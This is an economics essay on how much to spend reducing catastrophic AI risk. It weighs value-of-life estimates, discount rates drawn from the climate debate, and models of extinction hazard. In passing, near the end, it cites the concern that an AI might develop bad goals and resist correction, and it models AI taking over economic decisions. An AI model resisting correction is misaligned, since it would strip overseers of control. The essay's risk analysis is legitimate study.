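The estimates of effectiveness, all of which are judgments, differ even more than the estimates of risk. On Jones's baseline curve, the first $400 billion would lower the risk by about 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect the same sum to lower it by at least 0.1 points, about 20 times as much, though their package also covers pandemics and nuclear war. They defend the figure by imagining 1,000 worlds that fit what we know about ours and arguing that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. Gan is far more optimistic. In Gan's model, moving computing power from customers to safety research early in an AI takeoff cuts the chance of catastrophe from 25 to 14 percent, and customers lose about two months' worth of services.

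One way around this problem is to ask how much the spending would have to lower the risk to be worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley set aside a small part of their package, up to $10 billion over the decade, for AI safety and governance. On their cautious valuation, that $10 billion pays for itself if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 0.0016 percentage points. Spending 1 percent of US GDP for ten years would cost about $3.1 trillion and would have to lower the chance by nearly half a percentage point. It is easy to believe that the first few billion dollars would lower the risk enough, but much harder to be confident that trillions would.

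It isn't clear that AI safety could absorb so much money. In the transcript of a talk (*Chad Jones*, San Francisco Fed, 2025), Jones guesses that all the companies together spend about $1 billion a year on AI safety and says that $100 billion would be easy to justify. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* worried that spending $100 billion a year could leave the world worse off than spending nothing, citing as evidence that many people in the field already accuse one another of making the danger worse. A government could reduce the risk of doing harm by increasing its budget gradually and stopping what doesn't work, but this takes time, which is a reason to start before the large sums are needed.

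The economist Joshua Gans makes a more basic objection in *I think we will be ok*. He argues that the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow AI development dramatically, which people won't do because they value AI too much. This claim is too strong for safety work in general, since testing and security measures already exist, but it may be right about the most extreme danger. Lashkari similarly doubts that safety spending can be separated from decisions about AI development, because most published proposals for reducing the risk would affect both.

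If Gans is right, the absorption problem largely disappears, because the payment would be lost output rather than a research budget. The United States "spent" 4 percent of GDP on Covid-19 in this way. People stayed at home and businesses closed, so nobody had to find worthwhile projects to fund.

### From small risks to extinction

Covid-19 is also Jones's main evidence that people will give up a lot to avoid a small risk of death. The disease killed about 0.3 percent of Americans, and Jones thinks AI is at least as dangerous. But Lashkari points out that Covid clearly caused individual deaths and the costs of fighting it were well defined, while the danger from AI is more speculative. Climate change may be a closer comparison, though its trends are more predictable. Lashkari puts US spending to limit climate change at 0.6 to 1.2 percent, apparently of GDP.

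The 4 percent may also have been the wrong amount to spend on Covid. Jones replies that his earlier paper with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow found that Americans should have been willing to give up 28 percent of GDP to avoid the pandemic, given early estimates of the death rate. But that paper used the same kind of value-of-life figures, so it can't confirm them.

Economists infer these figures mostly from the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs, or from what people spend on smoke alarms. To apply them to AI, Jones has to assume that human extinction is exactly as bad as the sum of everyone's individual deaths. Most people would probably think extinction is worse, because it would also destroy everything they hoped to leave behind. Some philosophers disagree, and governments have not acted as if it were worse.

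In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) tests this with asteroids, which could also kill everyone. By a generous estimate, the US government has spent $3 billion defending against them. Chevalier guesses that this halved the risk to Americans, lowering each person's chance of dying in an impact over ten years by about 1.2 in 100,000. Among 340 million people, that would be about 4,000 lives saved on average, at roughly $0.75 million each. The equivalent figure in Jones's model is $7.5 million. If $0.75 million were the right value, even a 10 percent risk from AI would justify no spending under the corrected baseline.

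Chevalier accepts that Jones may still be right about what governments ought to spend. The public may find tiny probabilities hard to judge. Only 9 percent of American adults said in a 2023 survey that NASA should not defend the Earth against asteroids, so the low spending doesn't show that people object to paying. Spending may also be low because a country that deflects an asteroid protects every other country too, while one that pays for vaccines can give them to its own citizens first. Safety research resembles asteroid defence in this respect. The asteroid figure is therefore better evidence of what governments will do than of what safety is worth.

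Another commenter on the forum post objected that $10 million looks absurd when some charities can save a life for about $5,000. But the $10 million measures how much Americans would pay to protect themselves, which doesn't depend on how much charities spend to save a life. The $5,000 figure matters to someone who wants to save as many lives as possible, who should look for the cheapest way to do it and compare AI safety with alternatives such as malaria nets.

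Value-of-life figures also leave out disasters in which nobody dies. Lashkari mentions mass unemployment and the concentration of political power, and a permanent loss of human control could be another example. Counting them would raise the estimated value of safety, but they have no standard price.

### Why richer people pay more for safety

Jones's model implies that richer societies should spend a larger share of their income on safety, because the value of life rises with income. The idea comes from research on health care. In *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, Hall and Jones set out to explain why health care's share of US resources rose from 5.2 percent in 1950 to 15.4 percent in 2000. They argue that a third car adds much less to a person's life than the first did, while an extra year of life is as enjoyable as the year before, so people put more of each additional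 dollar into living longer as they get richer. Hall and Jones expected the best share to spend on health to exceed 30 percent by the middle of this century.

This result comes from a formula much like the one for AI safety. In both, the share of income spent rises with income if extra consumption loses value quickly enough and the spending remains effective. If medicine could never extend life beyond 100, for example, health spending would eventually stop rising.

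Extra consumption may not lose value as fast as the AI model assumes. Jones's assumption implies that a 1 percent rise in income raises the value of a statistical life by slightly more than 2 percent, but studies that Lashkari cites find a rise of only 0.5 to 1 percent. At the bottom of that range, the value of life grows more slowly than income, so getting richer would be a reason to spend a smaller share of income on safety.

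If Hall and Jones are right, people made much richer by AI would give up a larger share of their income for safety, and would miss it less. That seems to be a reason to let them pay for it, provided the danger comes after the wealth. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) expects the opposite order. The tasks that are hardest to automate limit how fast an economy can grow, so the large benefits of AI may take decades to arrive. A single capability, such as designing a lethal virus, could be enough to cause a catastrophe much sooner.

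## Choosing a discount rate: what the climate debate established

Jones discounts future wellbeing by 1 percent a year, while Shulman and Thornley tested rates as high as 7 percent for future money. Economists connect the two kinds of rate with the Ramsey rule, which comes from a 1928 paper by Frank Ramsey. They have argued about the rule most fiercely over climate change, where the costs of action fall now and much of the benefit comes a century or more later.

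### The Ramsey rule

An extra dollar may be worth less in the future because people will be richer by then and will get less out of it. It may also be worth less because the decision-maker cares less about later wellbeing, which is called pure time preference. The Ramsey rule adds the two effects.

Suppose that a person who consumes c gets an amount of wellbeing proportional to $c^{-\theta}$ from one more dollar. Here θ measures how fast extra consumption loses value. If θ is 1, someone twice as rich gets half as much from the dollar, and if θ is 2, a quarter as much. Consumption per person grows at a rate g, so after t years it is $c\,e^{gt}$. Pure time preference, ρ, multiplies the weight on wellbeing at that date by $e^{-\rho t}$. The value of a dollar in year t, compared with a dollar today, is then

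$$e^{-\rho t}\times\frac{(c\,e^{gt})^{-\theta}}{c^{-\theta}} = e^{-(\rho+\theta g)t},$$

so the dollar loses value at the yearly rate

$$\text{discount rate} = \rho + \theta g.$$

If growth is 2 percent a year, people will be twice as rich in about 35 years. With θ at 2, a dollar then will do only a quarter as much good as a dollar now, even if ρ is zero.

θ is partly a moral choice. A high value means that it is bad to take a dollar from a poorer generation for the sake of a richer one, so in a growing economy it favours the present. If people expected their descendants to be poorer, g would be negative and the same high θ would favour spending more on the future.

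### Stern and Nordhaus

In a 2006 review for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern called for fast, deep cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. He set pure time preference at 0.1 percent, θ at 1 and growth at 1.3 percent, which gives a discount rate of 0.1 + 1 × 1.3 = 1.4 percent. Ackerman's *Debating Climate Economics* points out that this was far below the rates in earlier climate models.

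William Nordhaus of Yale, who had built the best known of those models, used a discount rate of 5.5 percent (1.5 + 2 × 2). In *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006), he argued that the case for extreme immediate action depended on a near-zero discount rate and would fail under a more conventional one.

The table shows what it is worth today, at each rate, to avoid $1 trillion of harm at a later date.

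| Years until the harm | At Stern's 1.4% | At Nordhaus's 5.5% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $869 billion | $577 billion | 1.5-fold |
| 20 | $756 billion | $333 billion | 2.3-fold |
| 50 | $497 billion | $64 billion | 7.8-fold |
| 100 | $247 billion | $4 billion | 60-fold |

These figures use the continuous formula above. With interest added once a year, the gap at 100 years would be 53-fold.

Most of the gap comes from the disagreement about growth and θ rather than from impatience. Pure time preference accounts for only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between the two discount rates. Over a century, it makes a fourfold difference, while growth and θ make a 15-fold difference. Someone who rejected pure time preference but kept Nordhaus's other numbers would still discount at 4 percent. Nordhaus later used a rate of about 4.3 percent, which would shrink the 60-fold gap to about 18-fold.

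### Why a near danger is different

Switching from Nordhaus's discount rate to Stern's makes preventing a harm ten years away worth 1.5 times as much. If the danger is two years away, as it might be on Patel's forecast, the switch raises the value of prevention by about 9 percent. If it arrives in 2040, Erdil's median date, prevention is worth about 1.8 times as much. Other disagreements about AI safety are much larger. For example, estimates of how much risk $400 billion would remove differ by a factor of 20. A government that expects the danger within ten or fifteen years can therefore decide what to spend without settling most of the climate dispute.

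The choice of rate matters again when timelines are longer. On a 50-year timeline, the same safety programme can look well worth its cost at one rate and a waste of money at the other.

It also matters for a near danger if the decision-maker gives weight to all the generations that would have come afterwards. Suppose that extinction comes in ten years, and that otherwise the population and its average wellbeing would have stayed at today's level for ever. This loss is one of wellbeing, not money, so only pure time preference applies. Measured in years of humanity's present wellbeing, it is worth

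$$\frac{e^{-10\rho}}{\rho},$$

which is 990 years at Stern's 0.1 percent and 57 years at Nordhaus's 1.5 percent. The gap is 17-fold even though the catastrophe is only ten years away, because most of the loss comes long after it.

### Whether later wellbeing should count for less

Ramsey made the rule famous but thought it should include no pure time preference. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), he called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed the habit on weak imagination. Stern largely agreed and included the 0.1 percent only to allow for the chance that humanity does not survive.

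In *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), the philosopher Derek Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen made the fullest case against giving people less weight because they live later. They took the usual reasons for discounting one by one and argued that each justifies something else. An uncertain future benefit should count for less because of the uncertainty, but some harms in the far future, such as those from buried nuclear waste, are quite predictable. If future people are richer, a dollar will do less for them, but a broken leg will hurt just as much. People may owe more to their own children than to strangers, but this doesn't entitle them to poison strangers or justify reducing their concern by the same percentage every year. Cowen and Parfit saw no more reason to give a death less weight because it happens years later than because it happens miles away from the person who caused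 it.

Even a small discount rate has a large effect over long periods. With pure time preference at 1.5 percent a year, one death today counts as much as about 1,800 deaths 500 years from now.

One reply is that people do care less about the future, and a democratic government should respect its citizens' preferences. Impatience is common, but most of the evidence for it comes from choices people make about their own lives, where they bear the loss themselves. When a generation discounts its descendants' wellbeing, the loss falls on people who have no vote. It is also unclear what rate citizens would choose. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), which the UK Treasury commissioned, found that good estimates of society's preferences are scarce. It kept pure time preference at 0.5 percent, relying partly on expert opinion, and noted that some views of welfare require zero.

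Nordhaus relied more on market returns. If capital earns 5.5 percent a year, $4 billion invested today grows to about $1 trillion in a century. Spending $247 billion now to prevent $1 trillion of harm in 100 years would then be a poor way to help people in the 2120s, because the same money, if invested, would grow to about $60 trillion. This argument is strong if somebody actually keeps the money invested for a century and then gives it to the people who suffer the harm. But Cowen and Parfit objected that if the present generation spends the money instead, its descendants are not helped by the fact that it could have compensated them.

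Markets also offer more than one return. Freeman and Groom report that inflation-protected UK government bonds yield about 2 percent, while investors in shares expect roughly 5 points more. A planner who wants to copy the market could choose almost any rate between Stern's and Nordhaus's, depending on how much risk the project carries. In *Discounting Nordhaus*, Michl objects to copying the market at all. In the classical growth theory Michl uses, the saving decisions of capital owners determine the return on capital, so a government that takes its rate from the market adopts capital owners' preferences and applies them to everyone.

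The hardest objection for people who reject pure time preference is that it would require far too much of the present. Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist whose criticism of Stern the Cato Institute (2006) publicized, illustrated this with a simple economy in which investment earns 4 percent and all growth comes from saving. The best share of income to save is then

$$\frac{4-\rho}{4\,\theta},$$

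with ρ in percent. Stern's values give 3.9 ÷ 4, so people should save 97.5 percent of their income and live on the rest. This is absurd, but it depends heavily on θ. If θ is 3, the share falls to 32.5 percent with no change in pure time preference, and Dasgupta thought θ was the number that Stern should have raised. The economy in the example also has no technological progress, which would make later people richer without anyone having to save for them.

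Nordhaus's example was a "wrinkle" in the climate that would cost the world 0.01 percent of its output every year from 2200 onwards. The Cato Institute's *Nordhaus vs. Stern* quotes an early version of his critique, in which Stern's method justifies paying 15 percent of a year's world consumption today, about $7 trillion, to remove it. A rough calculation from Stern's three values gives about 8 percent, which is still startling. When θ is 1, a loss that stays at the same share of consumption keeps its full weight as people grow richer, so only the 0.1 percent annual discount for time reduces it. Half of the discounted loss falls after about 2890.

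Cowen and Parfit answered that people should openly state any limit on what one generation must sacrifice for others. This is more convincing than hiding the limit in a discount rate, because pure time preference not only protects the present generation from huge demands but also permits it to impose a terrible harm on people 500 years away for a small gain. The objection has little force against the AI safety budgets proposed so far, since the people who would pay for them are also among those at risk.

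### Rates that fall with the horizon

Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, showed in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998) that when nobody knows the right discount rate, people should average the present values that the candidate rates give, rather than the rates themselves. This produces a discount rate that falls as the horizon gets longer.

Suppose the economy will follow one of two equally likely paths, and the right discount rate is 1.4 percent on one and 5.5 percent on the other. Avoiding $1 trillion of harm in 100 years is worth $247 billion today on the first path and $4 billion on the second, an average of about $125 billion. A single rate of 2.1 percent gives the same value, while the average of the two rates, 3.45 percent, gives only $32 billion.

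| Years until the harm | Single rate with the same average present value |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2% |
| 50 | 2.5% |
| 100 | 2.1% |
| 200 | 1.7% |
| 500 | 1.5% |

Over long horizons, the high-rate path adds almost nothing to the average discount factor, so the effective discount rate approaches the low rate. Over ten years, both paths contribute to the average, and the effective rate is close to the simple average of the two rates. Weitzman's argument therefore changes little for a danger expected soon.

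Christian Gollier, a French economist, noticed that the same uncertainty can seem to imply a rate that rises with the horizon. If one averages the sums to which a dollar invested today might grow, instead of the present values, the rate for 100 years is 4.8 percent. Gollier and Weitzman resolved the conflict together in 2010. They showed that both methods give the same falling rate once the calculation allows for a dollar being worth less to people on a path where they are rich than on one where they are poor.

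The discount rate falls substantially over time only if the uncertainty is about lasting changes. If growth is high one decade and low the next, the differences cancel out over a century. Freeman and Groom tested this with data on British consumption from 1830 to 2025 and found that ordinary ups and downs are too small and too brief to lower the rate much. The possibility that growth will slow permanently lowers it by about 0.75 percentage points over a century, less than earlier UK guidance assumed.

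### Catastrophic tails

Weitzman later argued that the dispute about rates might be secondary. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) considers futures in which people are left with almost nothing. With θ at 2, an extra dollar does 100 times as much good as it does today if consumption has fallen to a tenth of today's level, 10,000 times as much at a hundredth, and a million times as much at a thousandth.

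Suppose the chances of these disasters are 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Multiplying each chance by the value of the dollar gives 0.1, 1 and 10, so each worse disaster adds more to the total, and the sum has no limit. Statisticians call this a fat tail, meaning that the chance of an extreme outcome shrinks too slowly to ignore. If each chance were a thousandth of the one before, the terms would shrink and the total would be modest. Weitzman thought climate risks probably had fat tails, because people have so little experience of severe warming that they cannot rule out extreme results.

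Taken literally, this "dismal theorem" means that people should give up almost everything today to leave a little more for the worst futures, though Weitzman did not read it that way. The calculation needs some limit on the loss, but the answer then depends mainly on that limit and on the thickness of the tail, and no one knows either well.

Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. People do not behave as if the second condition were true, since they accept small risks of death every day for modest gains. The same reasoning would also require unlimited spending against asteroids and every other conceivable disaster at once. In Nordhaus's climate model, ruin required a combination of a very sensitive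 climate, very severe damage and governments that failed to respond as the evidence came in.

Nordhaus is right that an infinite answer can't guide a budget. Jones's model avoids this problem by giving each life a finite value. But the argument that governments can respond in time is weaker for AI than for climate change, because warming takes decades and a dangerous capability might develop sooner. The theorem also matters less for AI than it may seem, because it was meant for disasters with tiny, unknown probabilities. At the risks many AI researchers report, the ordinary calculation already justifies spending.

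### What experts recommend and governments use

Economists disagree less than the quarrel between Stern and Nordhaus suggests. *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed more than 200 experts on long-term discounting. The median recommendation for a risk-free project was 2 percent, and more than three-quarters of the experts found that rate acceptable. In an earlier version of the paper, individual recommendations ran from 0 to 10 percent, with a mean of 2.27 percent. The experts agreed far more about the rate than about how to reach it, and most did not simply put their own estimates of growth, θ and pure time preference into the Ramsey rule. At 2 percent, avoiding $1 trillion of harm is worth $819 billion if the harm is ten years away and $135 billion if it is 100, much closer to Stern's figures than to Nordhaus's.

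The United States adopted this rate and then dropped it. From 2003, the White House budget office told agencies, in its Circular A-4 guidance on regulation, to use both 3 percent, for effects on consumption, and 7 percent, for effects on investment. In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced both with a uniform 2 percent, as EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* explains. For effects after 2079, the rate fell gradually to 1.1 percent, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell.

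Agencies had to use the new version for proposed rules from March 2024. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* recounts how the budget office withdrew it in February 2025 and brought back the 2003 text. In April 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) replaced the guidance on federal programmes with the 1992 version, which has a standard rate of 7 percent. The budget office also updates a set of much lower rates every year, most recently in *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs* (2026). These are for narrower questions, such as whether to lease or buy a building, and do not apply to regulation or to the costs and benefits of public investment.

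So an American official assessing AI safety in 2026 starts from discount rates of 3 and 7 percent. For a harm ten years away, raising the rate from 2 to 3 percent lowers the value of prevention by about 10 percent, and raising it from 2 to 7 percent lowers the value by about 40 percent. Shulman and Thornley's package passed a cost-benefit test at 7 percent, so the reversal does not change that result. For a harm 100 years away, prevention is worth about 150 times less at a flat 7 percent than at a flat 2 percent.

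Britain has moved in the other direction. The Treasury's guidance on public spending, the Green Book, had used 3.5 percent since 2003. This was made up of 0.5 percent for pure time preference, 2 percent for growth (with θ at 1) and 1 percent for catastrophic risk. The rate fell to 3 percent after 30 years and 2.5 percent after 75. Freeman and Groom, both of whom had worked on the expert survey, recommended new numbers in June 2026. Their version of the Ramsey rule is

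$$0.5 + 1.25\times 1.5 - 0.5 = 1.875\ \text{percent},$$

where the last 0.5 allows for rare economic disasters, which give people a reason to save more. They rounded the result to 2 percent after comparing it with bond yields, foreign guidance and the opinions of experts. They then added 1 percent because most public projects pay off best when the economy is doing well and people need the money least.

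The Treasury accepted the resulting 3 percent rate, announcing the cut in September and revising *The Green Book* on October 28. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and promised to reconsider the rate every five years, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, Hayden Holmes contrasts the 3 percent with a yield of around 5 percent on five-year government bonds. Most of that difference is probably inflation, which the Green Book rate excludes.

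One of the review's recommendations would suit AI safety better than the standard rate. Freeman and Groom proposed 1.5 percent for projects that work like insurance for society, such as preparing for pandemics, because these help most when people are worst off. Under their full schedules, in which rates fall over time, avoiding $1 trillion of harm in 100 years is worth about $75 billion today for a standard project and $337 billion for an insurance-like one. For harm ten years away, the difference is only about 16 percent. Safety work that prevents an economic collapse fits the insurance description well. Work that prevents extinction fits it less well, since extinction would leave nobody to be poor, and people may be very rich if it is avoided.

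Lives also need different treatment from money. The old Green Book discounted health at only 1.5 percent, on the reasoning that a year of healthy life doesn't lose value as people get richer. Freeman and Groom would use the standard rate for health too, but raise the money value of health over time. If that value grows by 2 percent a year and the discount rate is 3.5 percent, the two methods give nearly the same answer. An analyst who discounts at the full rate but keeps the value of a statistical life fixed at today's level undervalues future lives, by a factor of more than seven over 100 years at these rates.

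For the largest projects, which may change the economy's growth rate, Freeman and Groom advise the Treasury to work out directly how each outcome would affect people's welfare, rather than rely on a standard discount rate.

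## Adjusting the rate for fast growth and the risk of extinction

Advanced AI could make the economy grow much faster, and it could also bring the economy to an end. Either prospect raises the discount rate. If AI lifted growth in consumption per person to 10 percent a year, with θ at 2 and pure time preference at 1 percent, the Ramsey rule would give

$$1 + 2\times 10 = 21\ \text{percent},$$

compared with 5 percent when growth is 2 percent. Avoiding $1 trillion of harm ten years away would then be worth $122 billion today instead of $607 billion. So the more powerful people expect AI to be, the less reason they seem to have to spend money on making it safe.

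### Why survival keeps its value

The 21 percent rate is correct for extra consumption. Ten years of such growth would make people 2.7 times as rich, so an extra dollar would do them about a seventh as much good as it does now. Taking $100 from them would count for no more than taking $12 from people today, which strengthens the case for letting them pay.

The dollar value of survival, however, rises with growth. When an extra dollar is worth only a seventh as much to people, they will give up about seven times as many dollars for the same cut in the risk of death. A life valued at $10 million today would be worth about $74 million in ten years. Discounted at 21 percent a year, that is $9 million today, because the rise in the value of a life cancels the part of the discount rate that comes from growth, leaving only the pure time preference of 1 percent a year. Keeping the value fixed at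 $10 million would give only $1.2 million.

The studies Lashkari cites suggest that the value of a life rises no faster than income, which would make it about $27 million after ten years. But that finding also implies a θ of 1 or less. With θ at 1, the discount rate is 11 percent instead of 21 percent, and the life is again worth $9 million today. An analyst has to use the same θ for both the discount rate and the value of life.

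### When protection works as insurance

Growth is also uncertain. Suppose AI is equally likely to bring a boom, in which people consume three times as much as today, or a slump, in which they consume half as much. If θ is 2, an extra dollar does a ninth as much good as today in the boom and four times as much in the slump. A measure that saves $100 only in the slump saves as much on average as one that saves $100 only in the boom, but it does 36 times as much good.

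Freeman and Groom's lower rate for insurance-like projects allows for this. More generally, Dietz, Gollier and Kessler (2018), in *The climate beta*, use the formula

$$\text{discount rate} = \text{risk-free rate} + \beta\times\text{risk premium},$$

where β is the percentage by which a project's benefit rises if total consumption turns out 1 percent higher. Over the last 150 years in the United States, the risk-free rate has been about 1.6 percent and the risk premium about 4.8 points. A project with a β of 2 therefore gets a rate of 11.2 percent, and one with a β of zero gets 1.6 percent. If a project pays off mainly when people are poor, its β is negative. At −1, the rate would be −3.2 percent, and an expected saving of $1 trillion in ten years would be worth about $1.4 trillion today.

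Cutting greenhouse gas emissions has a negative β, as some economists had expected, if the main unknown is how much damage warming does, because people are poorest in the futures with the most damage. If the main unknown is how fast technology improves, β is positive, because a richer world emits more and has more to lose. Dietz and his co-authors ran a standard climate-economy model 50,000 times with ten uncertain inputs and found that uncertainty about technology had the larger effect. β was close to 1 for benefits up to about a century away, so emission cuts had no insurance value. A higher β raises both the discount rate and the expected benefit, and the effect on the benefit was larger, so the cuts were not a worse investment.

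Some AI safety work may resemble emission cuts in this respect. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), a paper by AI agents about AI share prices, argues that existential risk is highest in futures where AI is powerful enough to produce enormous growth. But work that prevents an economic collapse still deserves the lower, insurance-like rate.

No single discount rate suits both kinds of work. But in *The welfare cost of ignoring the beta*, Gollier (2023) observes that most public and private institutions use much the same rate whatever a project's risks, and he calls the resulting misallocation of capital "dire". For extinction itself, the value-of-life calculation is a better guide than β.

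### The paradox of doom

The chance of extinction affects the discount rate more directly than growth does. If there is a 1 percent chance that nobody will be alive next year, any benefit due next year is worth 1 percent less. The risk of extinction therefore adds to the discount rate in the same way as pure time preference.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, compare this hazard with the ordinary risk of death. A selfish person who faces a yearly death risk m and a yearly extinction risk M values a benefit next year at

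$$(1-m)(1-M)$$

of the same benefit today. For a family in which births replace deaths, m drops out, because the children can enjoy whatever the parents do not live to see. M remains, since extinction would kill the children too. People who come to believe that extinction is more likely should therefore become less patient, however much they care about their descendants. Growiec and Prettner conclude that greater danger weakens the incentive to prevent it, and that this helps explain why governments spend so little on catastrophic risks.

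This is not a very convincing account of how people behave. Growiec and Prettner themselves cite a review of experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33 percent a year on average. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) reports that the risk of death predicts discount rates 10 to 100 times lower than measured rates. Adding a percentage point for extinction would hardly change such impatient behaviour.

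The paradox might still hold for a rational planner. Growiec and Prettner allow one exception, for an intervention that people believe will lower the hazard. But AI safety spending is meant to lower the hazard, so the exception covers nearly all of it. Their model doesn't include spending on prevention, so it can't be used to estimate what that spending is worth.

A simple calculation can. Suppose that wellbeing stays at today's level until extinction, with pure time preference ρ and a permanent hazard h. The future is then worth

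$$\frac{1}{\rho+h}$$

years of present wellbeing. The table shows how much different cuts in the hazard add to this value if ρ is 1 percent.

| Hazard at the start | Gain from a cut of 0.1 points | Gain from a cut of one-tenth | Gain from removing the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 50 years |
| 10% a year | 0.08 years | 0.9 years | 91 years |

The paradox holds for small cuts. Lowering the hazard from 10 to 9.9 percent achieves little because people would still expect to survive only about ten years. But removing the hazard entirely is worth more when the danger is greater. With these two starting points, the paradox disappears once the cut reaches 90 percent, which is worth 41 years in both cases.

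The paradox also disappears if the risk is one-off. If people who get through the transition face no further hazard, their future is worth 100 years at the same 1 percent time preference. Lowering the one-off risk by 0.1 percentage points then adds 0.1 years, whether the risk starts at 1 percent or 10 percent. This is much less than 2.6 years because the risk is cut only once, while the cuts in the table last forever. A planner who treats a one-off AI risk as a permanent addition to the discount rate will therefore badly undervalue safety work.

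### Whether the danger passes

The length of the dangerous period is also central to a dispute about the value of reducing extinction risk. Some philosophers argue that reducing it has astronomical value because so many centuries could follow. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, replies that this argument works badly for people who think the risk is high. In Thorstad's simplest model, every century has the same value and the same risk of extinction. At a risk of 20 percent a century, humanity can expect only about four more centuries of value, compared with nearly a thousand at 0.1 percent.

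Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth a tenth of a century at any level of risk. A higher risk makes the cut larger in percentage points but shortens the future it protects by the same factor.

Reducing the risk can have astronomical value if the risk is high now and will soon be very low, an assumption Thorstad calls the "time of perils" hypothesis. The table shows the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 percent.

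| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% a century | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A later version of the paper, *High risk, low reward*, illustrates this with two people who each have a 20 percent chance of dying every day. The first is in danger for only a weekend, so it makes sense to do a great deal to survive, because a long life may follow. The second is in danger for a year, will almost certainly die anyway, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

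Thorstad doubts that growing wisdom or settling other planets would end the dangerous period soon. The argument Thorstad takes most seriously comes from a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. In this model, as in Hall and Jones's work on health, people spend more on survival as they get richer, eventually enough to push the hazard towards zero. Thorstad objects that the risk in the model comes from consumption, whereas the risks from AI and engineered pandemics come from new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the optimal amount on safety, which they have not done so far.

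Thorstad leaves out the possibility that AI ends the dangerous period, for example by putting civilization under a single authority that can control other risks. This is the most important case for AI safety, and in it greater danger makes prevention more valuable. If the danger ends with this century and the later risk is 0.1 percent per century, Thorstad's formula values cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth at 20 centuries, and cutting a 40 percent risk by a tenth at 40 centuries.

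In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner give reasons to doubt that surviving the transition would bring safety. An AI that starts with good goals might develop bad ones and resist correction, or the fast growth it produces might have harmful side effects that build up over decades. But a planner doesn't need to be confident that the danger will pass. Even a one-in-ten chance that it ends with this century makes the cut in extinction risk from 20 to 18 percent worth about two centuries of human existence. If the danger never passes, the cut is still worth ten years, which would justify a large safety budget.

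### How much risk faster growth could justify

The same models can show how much extinction risk people should accept in exchange for faster growth. Charles Jones examined this in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). Suppose that AI raises growth to 10 percent a year but brings an extinction hazard of 1 percent a year for as long as people use it. If they stop, the hazard ends and they keep the higher consumption. Using AI for another year is worthwhile if

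$$\text{growth rate} > \text{hazard}\times v,$$

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones sets v at about 6 today, so the gain at the start is 10 percent of a year's consumption and the expected loss is 6 percent. Because v rises as people get richer, they should stop when it reaches 10. If θ is 1, this takes 40 years. People then consume 55 times as much as at the start, having taken a one-in-three chance of extinction. If θ is 2, they should stop after four or five years and a risk of about 4 percent. With a hazard above about 1.7 percent a year, they should not start at all.

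Growiec and Prettner consider a one-off risk when AI takes over the main decisions in the economy. Either everyone dies at once, or growth rises from 1.75 percent to 30 percent a year forever. Pure time preference is 3 percent in their main case. The middle column of the table gives the highest risk a planner should accept. The last column repeats the calculation with Jones's value for a year of life.

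| θ | Growiec and Prettner's threshold | Threshold if a year of life is worth six years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | any risk short of certainty | any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

θ matters so much because wellbeing can grow without limit if θ is 1 or less, while above 1 it approaches a ceiling. But the tiny thresholds in the middle column also depend on how close to the ceiling people already are. The published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life would have no value. With θ at 2, they have already reached 99.998 percent of the highest possible wellbeing, so even unlimited wealth could add almost nothing. A year of life is then worth about 47,000 years of consumption, or about 430 if θ is 1.5. These values are far above anything that the evidence on the value of a statistical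 life supports.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that, with realistic values of θ, a planner should avoid AI of this kind unless it is almost completely safe. The more ordinary value of life gives thresholds of 8 to 16 percent, not far from the 5 and 10 percent medians in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, so the decision depends on whose estimate of the risk is right. Both sets of thresholds also assume that the only alternative to taking the risk now is giving up the technology forever. If safety research could lower the risk first, going ahead today might be a mistake even when the risk is below the threshold.

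A lower discount rate can favour either caution or risk-taking. With θ at 1 and 30 percent growth, Growiec and Prettner's planner accepts a one-off extinction risk of up to 69 percent if pure time preference is 1 percent, but only 34 percent if it is 5 percent. The more patient planner accepts more risk because it gives more weight to the centuries of wealth that follow success. If extinction is certain but delayed, the patient planner is more cautious, requiring at least 85 years of fast growth first, compared with 30 for the impatient one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has likewise found that discounting can favour either delay or haste in developing superintelligent AI.

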